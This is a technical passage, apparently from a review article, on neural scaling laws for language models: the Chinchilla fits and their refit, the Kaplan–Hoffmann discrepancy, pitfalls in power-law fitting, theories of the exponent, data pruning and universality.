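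Many developers went on to build larger models without using more text. By 2022 several models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters had trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were much too large for their budgets. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

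- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss for each amount of computation. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which they located by fitting a parabola. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

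That formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss of a model with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

With a fixed compute budget, making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less data. The size term in the loss then falls by about α per cent and the data term rises by about β per cent. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Since C = 6ND, the best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the two exponents are equal, model size and data should grow in proportion.

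Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It also predicted every kind of text in a standard test collection better than Gopher did, although its larger training set may have included some of that text.

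### One prediction with two sets of constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants predict a loss for Chinchilla itself of

1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849 = 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.921.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce these constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading the loss of each run from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. The same formula, fitted to these points, gives

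1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

The predictions differ by 0.053, which is more than Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher (0.046 with the original constants and 0.026 with the new ones). The disagreement grows for larger models. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.795. This is below the irreducible loss in the new fit, so no model of any size could reach it if the new constants are right.

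The two sets of constants also imply different advice for Chinchilla's budget:

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size | 41 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
| Best amount of data | 2.4 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The refitted constants agree with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla and with the other two methods, so the formula was adequate for this purpose and the mistake was in the fitting. The program that searched for the best constants averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. The result was so small that the program stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

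Hoffmann and colleagues reported a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas the original study probably had fewer than 500. Their own standard error is 0.018 for this exponent and 1,293 for B, which is more than half the estimate of B.

The best split is hard to measure because the loss changes so little near it. According to the refitted formula, using the 41-billion-parameter model instead of the 73-billion one would raise the loss by only 0.003, so an error of almost a factor of two in the recommended size would have done little harm at this budget. Gopher was much further from the best split. By the same formula, a well-balanced model could have matched its loss with about half the computation.

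### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Much of the disagreement over the best split came from what each group counted as a parameter. A language model's embedding stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding because their curves were cleaner without it. This reduced the parameter count of one of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, from 6.8 million to about 0.4 million. It reduced the count for a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 by only about 5 per cent. Between these two models, the total number of parameters grows 228-fold, but the number without the embedding grows 3,750-fold. Excluding the embedding therefore made the best model size seem to grow much faster with computation than it really did.

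*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the gap step by step, starting with a reproduction of Kaplan's set-up that gives an exponent close to 0.88 for the best model size. This matches Kaplan's figure before a correction for batch size (the number of tokens in each training step) lowered it to 0.73. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into word probabilities, lowers the reproduction's exponent to 0.699.

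Kaplan and colleagues also started every run with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the size of the training steps slowly increased. The warm-up took up a large part of short runs, so small models did worse than they should have. Correcting it lowers the exponent to 0.603, and also tuning the other training settings for each model size lowers it to 0.518, close to Hoffmann's result.

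Hoffmann and colleagues had offered another explanation. Kaplan's group reduced the step size on a schedule designed for 130 billion tokens, even when measuring the loss after far fewer. A model partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, which makes short training look worse than it is. However, the final exponent of 0.518 came from runs that did not reduce the step size, so Hoffmann's result does not require a matching schedule.

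In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that how parameters are counted is almost enough by itself to explain Kaplan's exponents. They trained transformers with only two layers. When they counted the embedding parameters, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate. When they left those parameters out, the exponents were 0.74 for size and 0.39 for data, compared with Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27. They suggest that the training settings may matter more in deeper networks.

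Kaplan's line for the best model size was straight over many orders of magnitude, but the advice based on it was wrong. The way of counting parameters and the warm-up affected small models more than large ones, which changed the line's slope but left it straight. Others have since confirmed Hoffmann's finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues cite one study in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text, so the ratio of 20 does not hold for all data.

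### What makes a power-law fit trustworthy

Leaving out the irreducible loss makes an exponent too small. If the true curve is L = E + a·x^(−α), its slope on logarithmic axes is not −α but

−α·(L − E)/L,

that is, the exponent times the reducible share of the loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and unlimited data, a model with about 245 million parameters has a loss of 2.4, of which 0.58 is reducible. A straight line through the curve at this point would have an exponent of 0.084, although the true value is 0.348. This probably explains much of the difference between Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and counted parameters differently.

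Barkeshli and colleagues demonstrated the effect on six published language models from the Pythia series. Adding the constant E nearly doubled the exponent for model size and reduced the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They write that in other cases, leaving E out can make the exponent too small by more than a factor of two. Because of this constant, a correct plot of the total loss should be curved on logarithmic axes. Subtracting E first would make the plot straight, but this requires a very accurate value of E, which usually has to come from the same fit.

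The small language exponents in Hestness's table may have the same problem, because that group also used a pure power law when it let the networks grow with the data. For translation networks of fixed size, where it included a constant, the exponents were 0.30 and 0.36 instead of 0.128. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data with a constant for each model size, most of the exponents for data were between 0.3 and 0.6. These values are much closer than the early fits to the range of 1/2 to 1 that physicists had calculated for simple classifiers, but they do not confirm that theory, which concerned the error rate of a different kind of model.

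A power law should also fit better than other plausible curves, a requirement central to Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's 2009 guide to testing claims about power-law distributions. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponentials of the form a + b·e^(−cx), and the power laws usually had a squared error 5 to 100 times smaller. This rules out the exponential but doesn't show that a power law is the best description. An exponential is a weak competitor because nearly all of its drop occurs within a narrow range of x, whereas the measured losses keep falling as x grows by several orders of magnitude.

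More flexible curves fit the recovered Chinchilla data better than Hoffmann's formula does. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses with a small neural network and with another standard method that assumes no particular formula. Both had about half the squared error of Hoffmann's formula on runs left out of the fit. The exponent for data also varied with model size, whereas the formula requires a single value. The group therefore advises against using the formula to find the best split of compute between model size and data, although on these data its answer was close to theirs.

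How closely a formula fits existing runs is a poor guide to how well it extrapolates. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with one that combines model size and data more as Kaplan's does. On one collection of runs, the two formulas explained 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the variation in loss. When extrapolated to larger models, Hoffmann's formula had about three times the error of the other, though for the most distant predictions the two were almost equally inaccurate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects scaling laws to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many different models describe the same data about equally well.

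The curve may also bend outside the fitted range. Hestness and colleagues describe three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and their image networks learned almost nothing from fewer than about 25 pictures per category. With more data, the loss follows a power law, and it finally flattens as it approaches the irreducible error. Kaplan and colleagues' graph of loss against computation has a lump where the best network changes from one layer to two, and they excluded one-layer networks from their fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

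Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one bend, it is

L = E + a·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

Well below x = d the exponent is c₀, well above it the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further bend adds three more constants, so the formula can fit many shapes but needs more data to estimate the constants. If all the runs are well below the bend, the last factor is close to 1 and the runs provide almost no information about d or c₁, so a forecaster cannot rule out a bend just beyond the largest model.

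How well researchers tune each network also affects the result. When the loss of Hestness's language models rose above the power-law line on larger datasets, the group took this as a sign of poor tuning, and changing the training settings closed much of the gap. This is reasonable engineering, but looking for mistakes only in the runs that miss the line makes the power law harder to refute. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that perfect tuning might remove the power law in model size, since small networks often fail because training does not find good weights that do exist. They also found that the fitted constants change with the range of runs included, even for the Chinchilla data, and the usual margins of error leave out this uncertainty.

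The best safeguard is to fit the formula without the largest runs and then predict them. Viering and Loog recommend this because a learning-curve formula can overfit like any other model. Cortes and colleagues did it in 1993 over a fivefold increase in data, and OpenAI later did it for GPT-4's loss over a much larger increase in compute. Chinchilla was also a test of this kind, using about 190 times the compute of the largest of the nine fixed budgets, but it tested the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data more than it tested the formula. Only two large models, Chinchilla and Gopher, could be compared, and by the refitted formula a model with 41 billion parameters would have beaten Gopher almost as clearly. Chinchilla's success therefore could not show which set of constants was right.

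## Why the loss follows a power law and what sets its exponent

Engineers can measure the exponent of a neural scaling law without knowing where it comes from. A theory should explain why the loss falls as a power law and predict the exponent from something other than the loss curve. Most proposed theories attribute the power law to structure in the data, but they differ on which structure matters.

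### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start with the textbook problem of approximating a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. A model can divide the d-dimensional cube of inputs into N small cubes, each with sides of length s = N^(−1/d), and use one constant value in each. Within a small cube the function varies by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d).

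A sloping plane in each cube does better. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the function and is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴:

L ∝ N^(−4/d).

ReLU networks compute functions made of linear pieces. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network can adjust about as many pieces independently as it has parameters. A language model's loss above its irreducible level grows as the square of small errors, so it should have the same exponent as squared error.

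If d were the number of pixels in a photograph, the exponent would be almost zero. Sharma and Kaplan therefore conjecture that a network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions, that keeps only the features that matter for the task. With d = 10, the exponent is 0.4 and halving the loss takes 5.7 times as many parameters. With d = 50, the exponent is 0.08 and it takes about 5,800 times as many. According to the theory, the power law covers such a wide range of model sizes because halving the side of each cube requires 2^d times as many parameters.

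Testing the formula requires measuring d without using the loss. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is half of them on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

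In experiments with teacher and student networks, the measured d was very close to 4/α. The theory also passed two tests that would have been hard to pass by accident. When the loss was the error raised to a power p instead of squared, the theory predicted an exponent of 2p/d, and the measured exponents matched. In the other test, the teacher added two functions of three inputs each. The data then had about six dimensions, but a network can learn the two functions separately. The theory therefore predicted an exponent near 4/3 instead of 4/6, and the experiment confirmed this.

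The evidence from real data is weaker. The formula worked quite well for small networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but the power laws were less clear on three other image datasets. For language, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They consider this consistent with the theory because 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, and a network can learn a function with simple structure faster.

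But a lower limit of 4/90 = 0.044 on the exponent rules out very little. The mismatch is also larger for the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, which implies only 11.5 dimensions. Above about 20 dimensions, measurements of the dimension are unreliable and usually too low. When Sharma and Kaplan used only the tokens of a single passage, they found a dimension of about 7 and suggested that a single dimension may not be enough to describe text.

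They also considered how the power law might end. If the surface is thin in some directions, like a pancake, small networks would not detect its thickness. Once larger networks detected it, the dimension would rise and the exponent would fall. Researchers could not predict this bend from runs with smaller networks.

### Shortage of data and shortage of parameters

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) applied the same argument to the amount of data. With D training examples on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). A network that fits every training example can go wrong only between them, so its loss should fall roughly as D^(−4/d). They call this scaling "resolution-limited" because more data lets the network resolve finer detail.

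They distinguish it from variance-limited scaling, which occurs when the other resource is the bottleneck. For example, a small network trained on a very large dataset ends up close to the weights it would reach with unlimited data. Different samples of D examples give slightly different weights, with a variance proportional to 1/D. If the loss depends smoothly on the weights, its average exceeds its limit by an amount also proportional to 1/D, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data or the architecture. The same reasoning gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a very wide network trained on few examples.

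Bahri and colleagues confirmed both values by training networks with about a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about a hundred examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several architectures, image datasets and types of loss. In the resolution-limited case, their teacher and student networks followed the 4/d rule, but the relationship was less clear for standard image datasets. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, but merging the categories of CIFAR-100 into broader ones barely changed it. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels.

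Both kinds of scaling can occur in the same model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that in linear models the exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1. Hoffmann's formula conflicts with this because its data term, B/D^β, keeps the exponent β even when the model is small and data is plentiful. By the variance argument, the exponent should then be 1. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, Kaplan's group chose its joint formula for model size and data so that the exponent would become 1 in this case. If the smoothness assumption holds for language models, Hoffmann's formula should be least reliable for small models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal.

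### Power laws in the spectrum

A linear model makes the calculation explicit. Such a model adds up fixed features of the input, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The features vary together across the data, and the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix measure how much the data varies along each independent direction. Ordered from largest to smallest, these eigenvalues form the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues suppose that it follows a power law,

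λ_i = i^(−(1+a)),

where i is the rank. Roughly speaking, D examples allow the model to learn the D strongest directions. The loss comes from the rest, and the sum of i^(−(1+a)) over all i above D is approximately D^(−a)/a. The exponent of the loss is therefore a. For example, with a = 0.5 the sum is about 0.2 after 100 directions and 0.02 after 10,000.

This shortcut is accurate only when a is large, but Bahri and colleagues obtained the same exponent more generally with the replica method, which physicists had used for perceptrons. The exponent is the same whether parameters or data are in short supply. They tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, using the outputs of random networks as features. They found that the two loss exponents agreed with the one measured from the spectrum.

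The spectral theory includes the dimension theory as a special case. On a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of a smooth model must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where t measures smoothness. If they fall at this rate, the loss exponent is t/d, again inversely proportional to the dimension.

If the data's spectrum stops following a power law, the loss should too. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) jointly solves a model of the data and a model that learns from random features, for large datasets and many parameters. In the solution, the spectrum's power law carries over to the loss, but it has a finite extent, so performance eventually plateaus. Forecasting such a plateau for a language model would require knowing where the power law in text ends. Without knowing this, someone fitting the loss curve could easily mistake the plateau for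 the irreducible loss.

These calculations treat the features as fixed. This is accurate for very wide networks whose initial weights are scaled so that training barely changes their features, but language models learn features such as syntax during training. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features gave noticeably better scaling than random ones. Simon and colleagues write that fixed-feature theories often overestimate how much data a network needs. The spectrum of the raw data therefore does not determine the exponent of a network that learns its features.

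### Features that share dimensions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attributed the power law to how the network stores features. A language model of width m represents each token by a list of m numbers. It may need many more than m features, and must then store them along directions that are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Reading out one feature then picks up some interference from the others.

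In a model of width m, the squared overlap of two random directions is 1/m on average, so if the interference accounts for most of the loss, doubling the width should halve the reducible part. Liu's group found this scaling in a small model with strong superposition for many distributions of feature frequency, not only power laws. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. The group also reported that published language models have strong superposition and a loss that falls roughly as 1/m.

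When developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so the loss should fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent is close to the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348. If they increase only the width, N grows as m² and the exponent should be 1/2, so the agreement depends partly on the model shapes developers choose. The theory does not predict the exponent for data.

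### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponents of particular language models in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They reasoned that a model trained on more text can detect connections between words that are further apart, and that this accounts for most of the improvement in its loss.

The derivation uses two properties of text. The first is the uncertainty H_n about the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens and uses them perfectly. It is measured in the same units as the loss, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

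H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The second property is the correlation between tokens n places apart. A table records, for every pair of tokens, how much more or less often the second follows the first at that distance than it would by chance. The table's largest singular value measures the strongest correlation, which falls roughly as n^(−β).

A model has to detect these correlations in a limited sample. With D training tokens, the random error in the measured frequencies is proportional to D^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2), which gives a maximum useful distance of

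n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

If the model makes good use of all the tokens within this distance and none beyond it, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. Substituting n* into the first power law gives

L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For example, with β = 0.88 the useful distance doubles when the dataset grows 3.4-fold. If γ is 0.325, each doubling removes 20 per cent of the reducible loss.

The derivation assumes that the model learns to use nearby tokens faster than the range of context it can use grows. If the loss from poor use of nearby tokens falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than D^(−γ/(2β)), as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models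 with fixed features.

They trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories and of WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The ranges for the fitted exponents below are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
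| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The predictions agree well with the fits to small datasets. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as larger datasets are included, and with 12 points the fitted range barely touches the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail when the useful distance approaches the longest context the model can read. On WikiText, the agreement holds throughout, but the prediction is less precise.

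Cagnetta and colleagues also performed a scaling collapse. For each context length n, they plotted the model's loss against the amount of data, multiplied the loss by n^γ and divided the data by n^(2β). The curves for different n fell approximately on a single curve. This is a stricter test than matching the overall exponent, because the same γ and β must align many curves. For a Llama-style transformer on TinyStories, however, the best collapse required a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With that value, the formula gives a loss exponent of 0.25, but the learning curve agreed with 0.185. They did not explain this discrepancy.

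Their formula has no constant fitted to the learning curves, but it does need γ, which they estimated from the losses of trained language models because counting every possible context is impractical. For TinyStories they used contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, and for WikiText only the first three points. γ describes how the loss changes with context length, while the prediction is about how it changes with the amount of data, so the argument is not circular. Other kinds of model, including one that simply counts strings of tokens, gave consistent curves. Still, predicting the exponent for a new body of text would require first training a good model on it.

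Their fits also appear to leave out the irreducible loss, since they fitted straight lines to the losses on logarithmic axes. This makes exponents too small, which may partly explain why 0.185 and 0.141 are well below the 0.3 to 0.6 from fits to the Chinchilla data that include a constant. The omission would reduce γ and the loss exponent by the same factor wherever the losses are equal, so the relation between them could hold even if neither number is the true exponent.

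The largest datasets gave a useful distance of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The theory's formula therefore implies that the loss exponent should change once the useful distance passes that distance, unless γ changes to compensate.

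### Power laws from data that has none

Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss followed power laws even when the data contained none. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next position in a random walk on a network of 8,192 points. The network had about 53,000 links, placed at random, so most points had close to 13 neighbours, and the walk moved to each neighbour with equal probability. Correlations in such a walk decay exponentially with distance, and neither the points nor the links have power-law frequencies.

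The transformer's loss nevertheless followed power laws, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The power-law fits had a smaller squared error than the best exponentials, by a factor of 24 for the data curves and about 7 for the model-size curves.

A simple way to solve the task is to count how often each point follows each other point. The excess loss of this method falls as 1/D, the variance-limited rate, which is an exponent of 1. The transformer's exponent is smaller, at 0.75, so it must depend on how the transformer learns as well as on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity even when the data has none. They also caution that the random-walk results required careful tuning of the training settings.

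These results are consistent with the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues. Only the walker's current position helps to predict the next one, so the useful distance is always one step. The improvement must come from better use of that step, which the exponent δ describes. A power law in the loss can therefore arise from power laws in the data, but does not require them.

Another of Barkeshli's experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. The group generated artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, with frequencies taken from real text. The exponent for data was 0.55 for the artificial text and 0.41 or 0.51 for real text, depending on the training set-up. Removing all the longer-range structure made little difference to the exponent, although Cagnetta's theory attributes the exponent to that structure. But the transformers had only two layers, and Cagnetta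 and colleagues expect their theory to fail for shallow networks, so repeating the comparison with deep networks would be a good test.

The exponent for model size changed more. It was 0.98 for the artificial text, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer. On real text it was 0.50 in one set-up and 0.35 in another, so the text alone does not determine this exponent either.

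### Choosing between the theories

A straight line on logarithmic axes has only one slope, so any theory with one adjustable number can match it. The dimension of the data, the decay of its spectrum and the frequencies of its features can each produce a wide range of exponents. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three distinct explanations for resolution-limited scaling alone, and the superposition theory and Cagnetta's formula have appeared since. Another proposal, from 2023, is that a model learns many separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

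Some of these theories are compatible, such as the dimension and spectral theories. Others concern different exponents: the superposition theory is about scaling with model size, and Cagnetta's formula is about scaling with data. But the theories conflict on whether the loss would still follow a power law if the data contained no power laws. The random-walk experiment supports theories that do not need power-law data, at least for simple tasks, though it does not show which mechanism operates in a language model trained on real text.

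A theory gains support when researchers measure its inputs separately and it correctly predicts the exponent. The dimension theory passed this test for artificial tasks but not for language, and the spectral theory passed it for models with fixed features. Cagnetta's theory has passed it for two small text datasets, which makes it the strongest case so far of physical reasoning that predicts an exponent for language models instead of describing one already fitted. But it came years after the measurements of Hestness, Kaplan and Hoffmann, and it doesn't predict the irreducible loss or the height of the curve, both of which are needed to forecast an actual loss.

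Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, but when they ask why the loss follows a power law and what determines its exponent, they answer, "We still do not know." They count Cagnetta's result as progress, but they know of no theory that can reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic datasets and architectures. A given dataset may also not have a single exponent to predict. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the exponent can change with how the data is prepared and whether the network learns its own features.

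### Beating the power law by selecting examples

If the exponent depends on the data, choosing the data differently might change it. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, using the teacher and student perceptrons that physicists had studied in the 1980s and 1990s. They calculated that with a good enough method of ranking examples, the error could fall faster than any power of the number of examples used for training, possibly exponentially.

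A simplified calculation shows why. A random example teaches the student something only if the student would have labelled it wrongly, and the probability of that is the current error, ε. Each useful example reduces the error by an amount proportional to ε, so a random example reduces it on average by an amount proportional to ε². This gives dε/dα = −ε², where α is the number of examples per weight, and for large α the solution is ε = 1/α. As the student improves, a smaller fraction of the examples is useful. Selecting examples close enough to the boundary between the two classes makes every one useful. The equation then becomes dε/dα = −cε for some constant c, and the error falls as e^(−cα).

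Sorscher's group calculated that it is best to keep the hard examples, those close to the boundary, when data is plentiful, and the easy ones when it is scarce. The share of data discarded also has to increase as the dataset grows, because with a fixed share the error eventually returns to a power law.

The group then tested the prediction on standard image-recognition networks, using a set of photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10, and the much larger ImageNet. As predicted, the error fell faster than a power law as the selected dataset grew. The prediction came from statistical physics before the experiments, which could have refuted it. They confirmed the faster decline but not a particular exponent.

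In practice, the ranking is the difficult part. Most existing methods the group tried worked poorly on ImageNet, and the best ones needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. The group developed a method that needs less computation and no labels, and it performed about as well as the best ones.

Selection also reduces the amount of data used for training more than the amount that must be collected. In the simplified calculation, only a fraction of about ε of random examples is close enough to the boundary to be useful, so finding each one requires searching about 1/ε candidates. The total number of candidates over training is again proportional to 1/ε. The error therefore still falls as a power law in the amount of data collected, even though it falls exponentially in the amount used for training.

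## How far different networks behave alike

In physics, universality means that systems with different microscopic details share exponents. Deep-learning researchers use the word for several kinds of similarity between networks, and each kind needs its own evidence.

| What networks might share | What researchers compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents | How fast the loss of different architectures falls with more data or parameters, on the same dataset | Exponents that differ by more than the fitting error |
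| Training curves | The loss of small and large models over the course of training, after rescaling | Rescaled curves that differ by more than repeated runs of one model |
| Internal representations | Which inputs different networks treat as similar | Similarity no higher than chance, or similarity that does not rise as networks improve |

Physicists can also derive universality from a fixed point of the renormalization group, a set of parameter values that zooming out leaves unchanged. Critical systems that differ only in irrelevant parameters approach the same fixed point, and their exponents follow from how quickly small deviations grow near it. Most evidence for universality in neural networks comes from observation, without such a derivation.

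### Exponents across architectures and datasets

A better architecture can lower a loss curve without changing its slope, as Hestness and colleagues found for word prediction. With an exponent of 0.185, a design that lowers the reducible loss by 10 per cent has the same effect as training on 77 per cent more data.

Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation. In their theory, the exponent depends only on the statistics of the text, provided that the network learns to use nearby tokens quickly enough. They suggest that all architectures meeting this condition form a universality class, with the same exponent on any given dataset but different constants in front of the power law. The class might include convolutional networks and state-space models (which read text in order and keep a running summary), but the learning curves they compared with the theory came from transformers.

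Other changes of architecture probably do change the slope. Shallow networks and kernel methods, whose features stay fixed during training, cannot learn even simple artificial grammars, so Cagnetta and colleagues expect them to have much worse exponents. Convolutional networks can do better than transformers on some artificial hierarchical data, in which small groups of symbols combine into larger ones. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so what it learns about a group in one place also works elsewhere. This advantage may not carry over to real language, but it raises the possibility of a class with larger exponents than transformers.

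If researchers moved a network to another class whenever its exponent differed, no result could refute the claim of universality. The proposal by Cagnetta and colleagues avoids this problem because its condition can be checked separately, by measuring how fast the loss from poor use of nearby tokens falls. A network that met the condition but had a different exponent on the same text would refute the proposal.

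Exponents also differ between datasets (0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText), so there is no universal exponent for learning. Universality classes in physics are much broader because they depend on a few properties that are often the same, even in a fluid and a magnet. In Cagnetta's theory, the exponent depends on two statistics of the text that can take any value, so each dataset may have its own exponent. The variance-limited exponent of 1 is an exception, but it does not apply when a shortage of data limits the network.

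### A fixed point for wide networks

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, derived a form of universality from a fixed point. Their theory covers very wide networks whose features hardly change during training. It splits the function to be learned into components k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, ordered from those the network learns most easily to those it learns least easily. The eigenvalue λ_k, which measures how easily the network learns component k, falls as k^(−(1+a)). With D examples, the network learns a fraction

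λ_k / (λ_k + κ/D)

of component k, where κ is the strength of the noise in training. It therefore learns the components up to about k = (D/κ)^(1/(1+a)) and mostly misses the rest.

To zoom out, the physicists remove the components with the highest k, renumber the rest to fill the original range, and calculate how the parameters change. The ratio D/κ grows, so it is relevant. U, the strength of a correction that represents finite width or a fourth-power term in the loss, also grows. A correction would be irrelevant only if its strength explicitly decreased with k. In an ordinary magnet, each parameter grows or shrinks with a definite exponent, but here the exponent for U can lie anywhere within an interval. The components are discrete and the correction couples all of them, so different effects of U grow at different rates.

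Details of a magnet become unimportant at large scales because they are irrelevant, meaning that their effects shrink as one zooms out. In this theory, the details are relevant, so their effects grow, and they become unimportant only as the amount of data increases. Zooming out removes the components that the network has not learned and stops at those it has. With more data it stops sooner, so U grows less. Networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as they see more data, and they all approach the behaviour of an infinitely wide network, which is the fixed point.

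Fitted exponents may approach the limiting exponent very slowly. In the group's numerical example, a is 0.2, and the main part of the training loss falls as D^(−1/6). The most persistent correction falls as D^(−1/3), so its size relative to the main part shrinks as D^(−1/6), and reducing that ratio tenfold takes a million times as much data. Two networks with the same limiting exponent could therefore have different fitted exponents over any measurable range.

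The limiting exponent depends on a, which varies with the data and the architecture. The theory therefore explains why finite width and the exact form of the loss may not matter, but not why two different architectures would share an exponent. It also does not cover networks that learn their own features, as language models do. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning has no agreed definition of scale or of zooming out, whereas physicists have both for magnets.

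### Training curves of different sizes

The evidence for shared training curves is more precise. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next symbol in chess games or the next pixel in small images. They increased the models' width from 768 to 2,048, kept the depth at three layers, and trained each model on the compute-optimal amount of data for its size.

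They rescaled each curve in two ways. The horizontal axis became x, the fraction of training completed. On the vertical axis, they subtracted the irreducible loss E and divided by the reducible loss at the end of the same run:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E).

All the rescaled curves end at 1 by construction. Before that point they could differ, but they nearly coincided for all model sizes.

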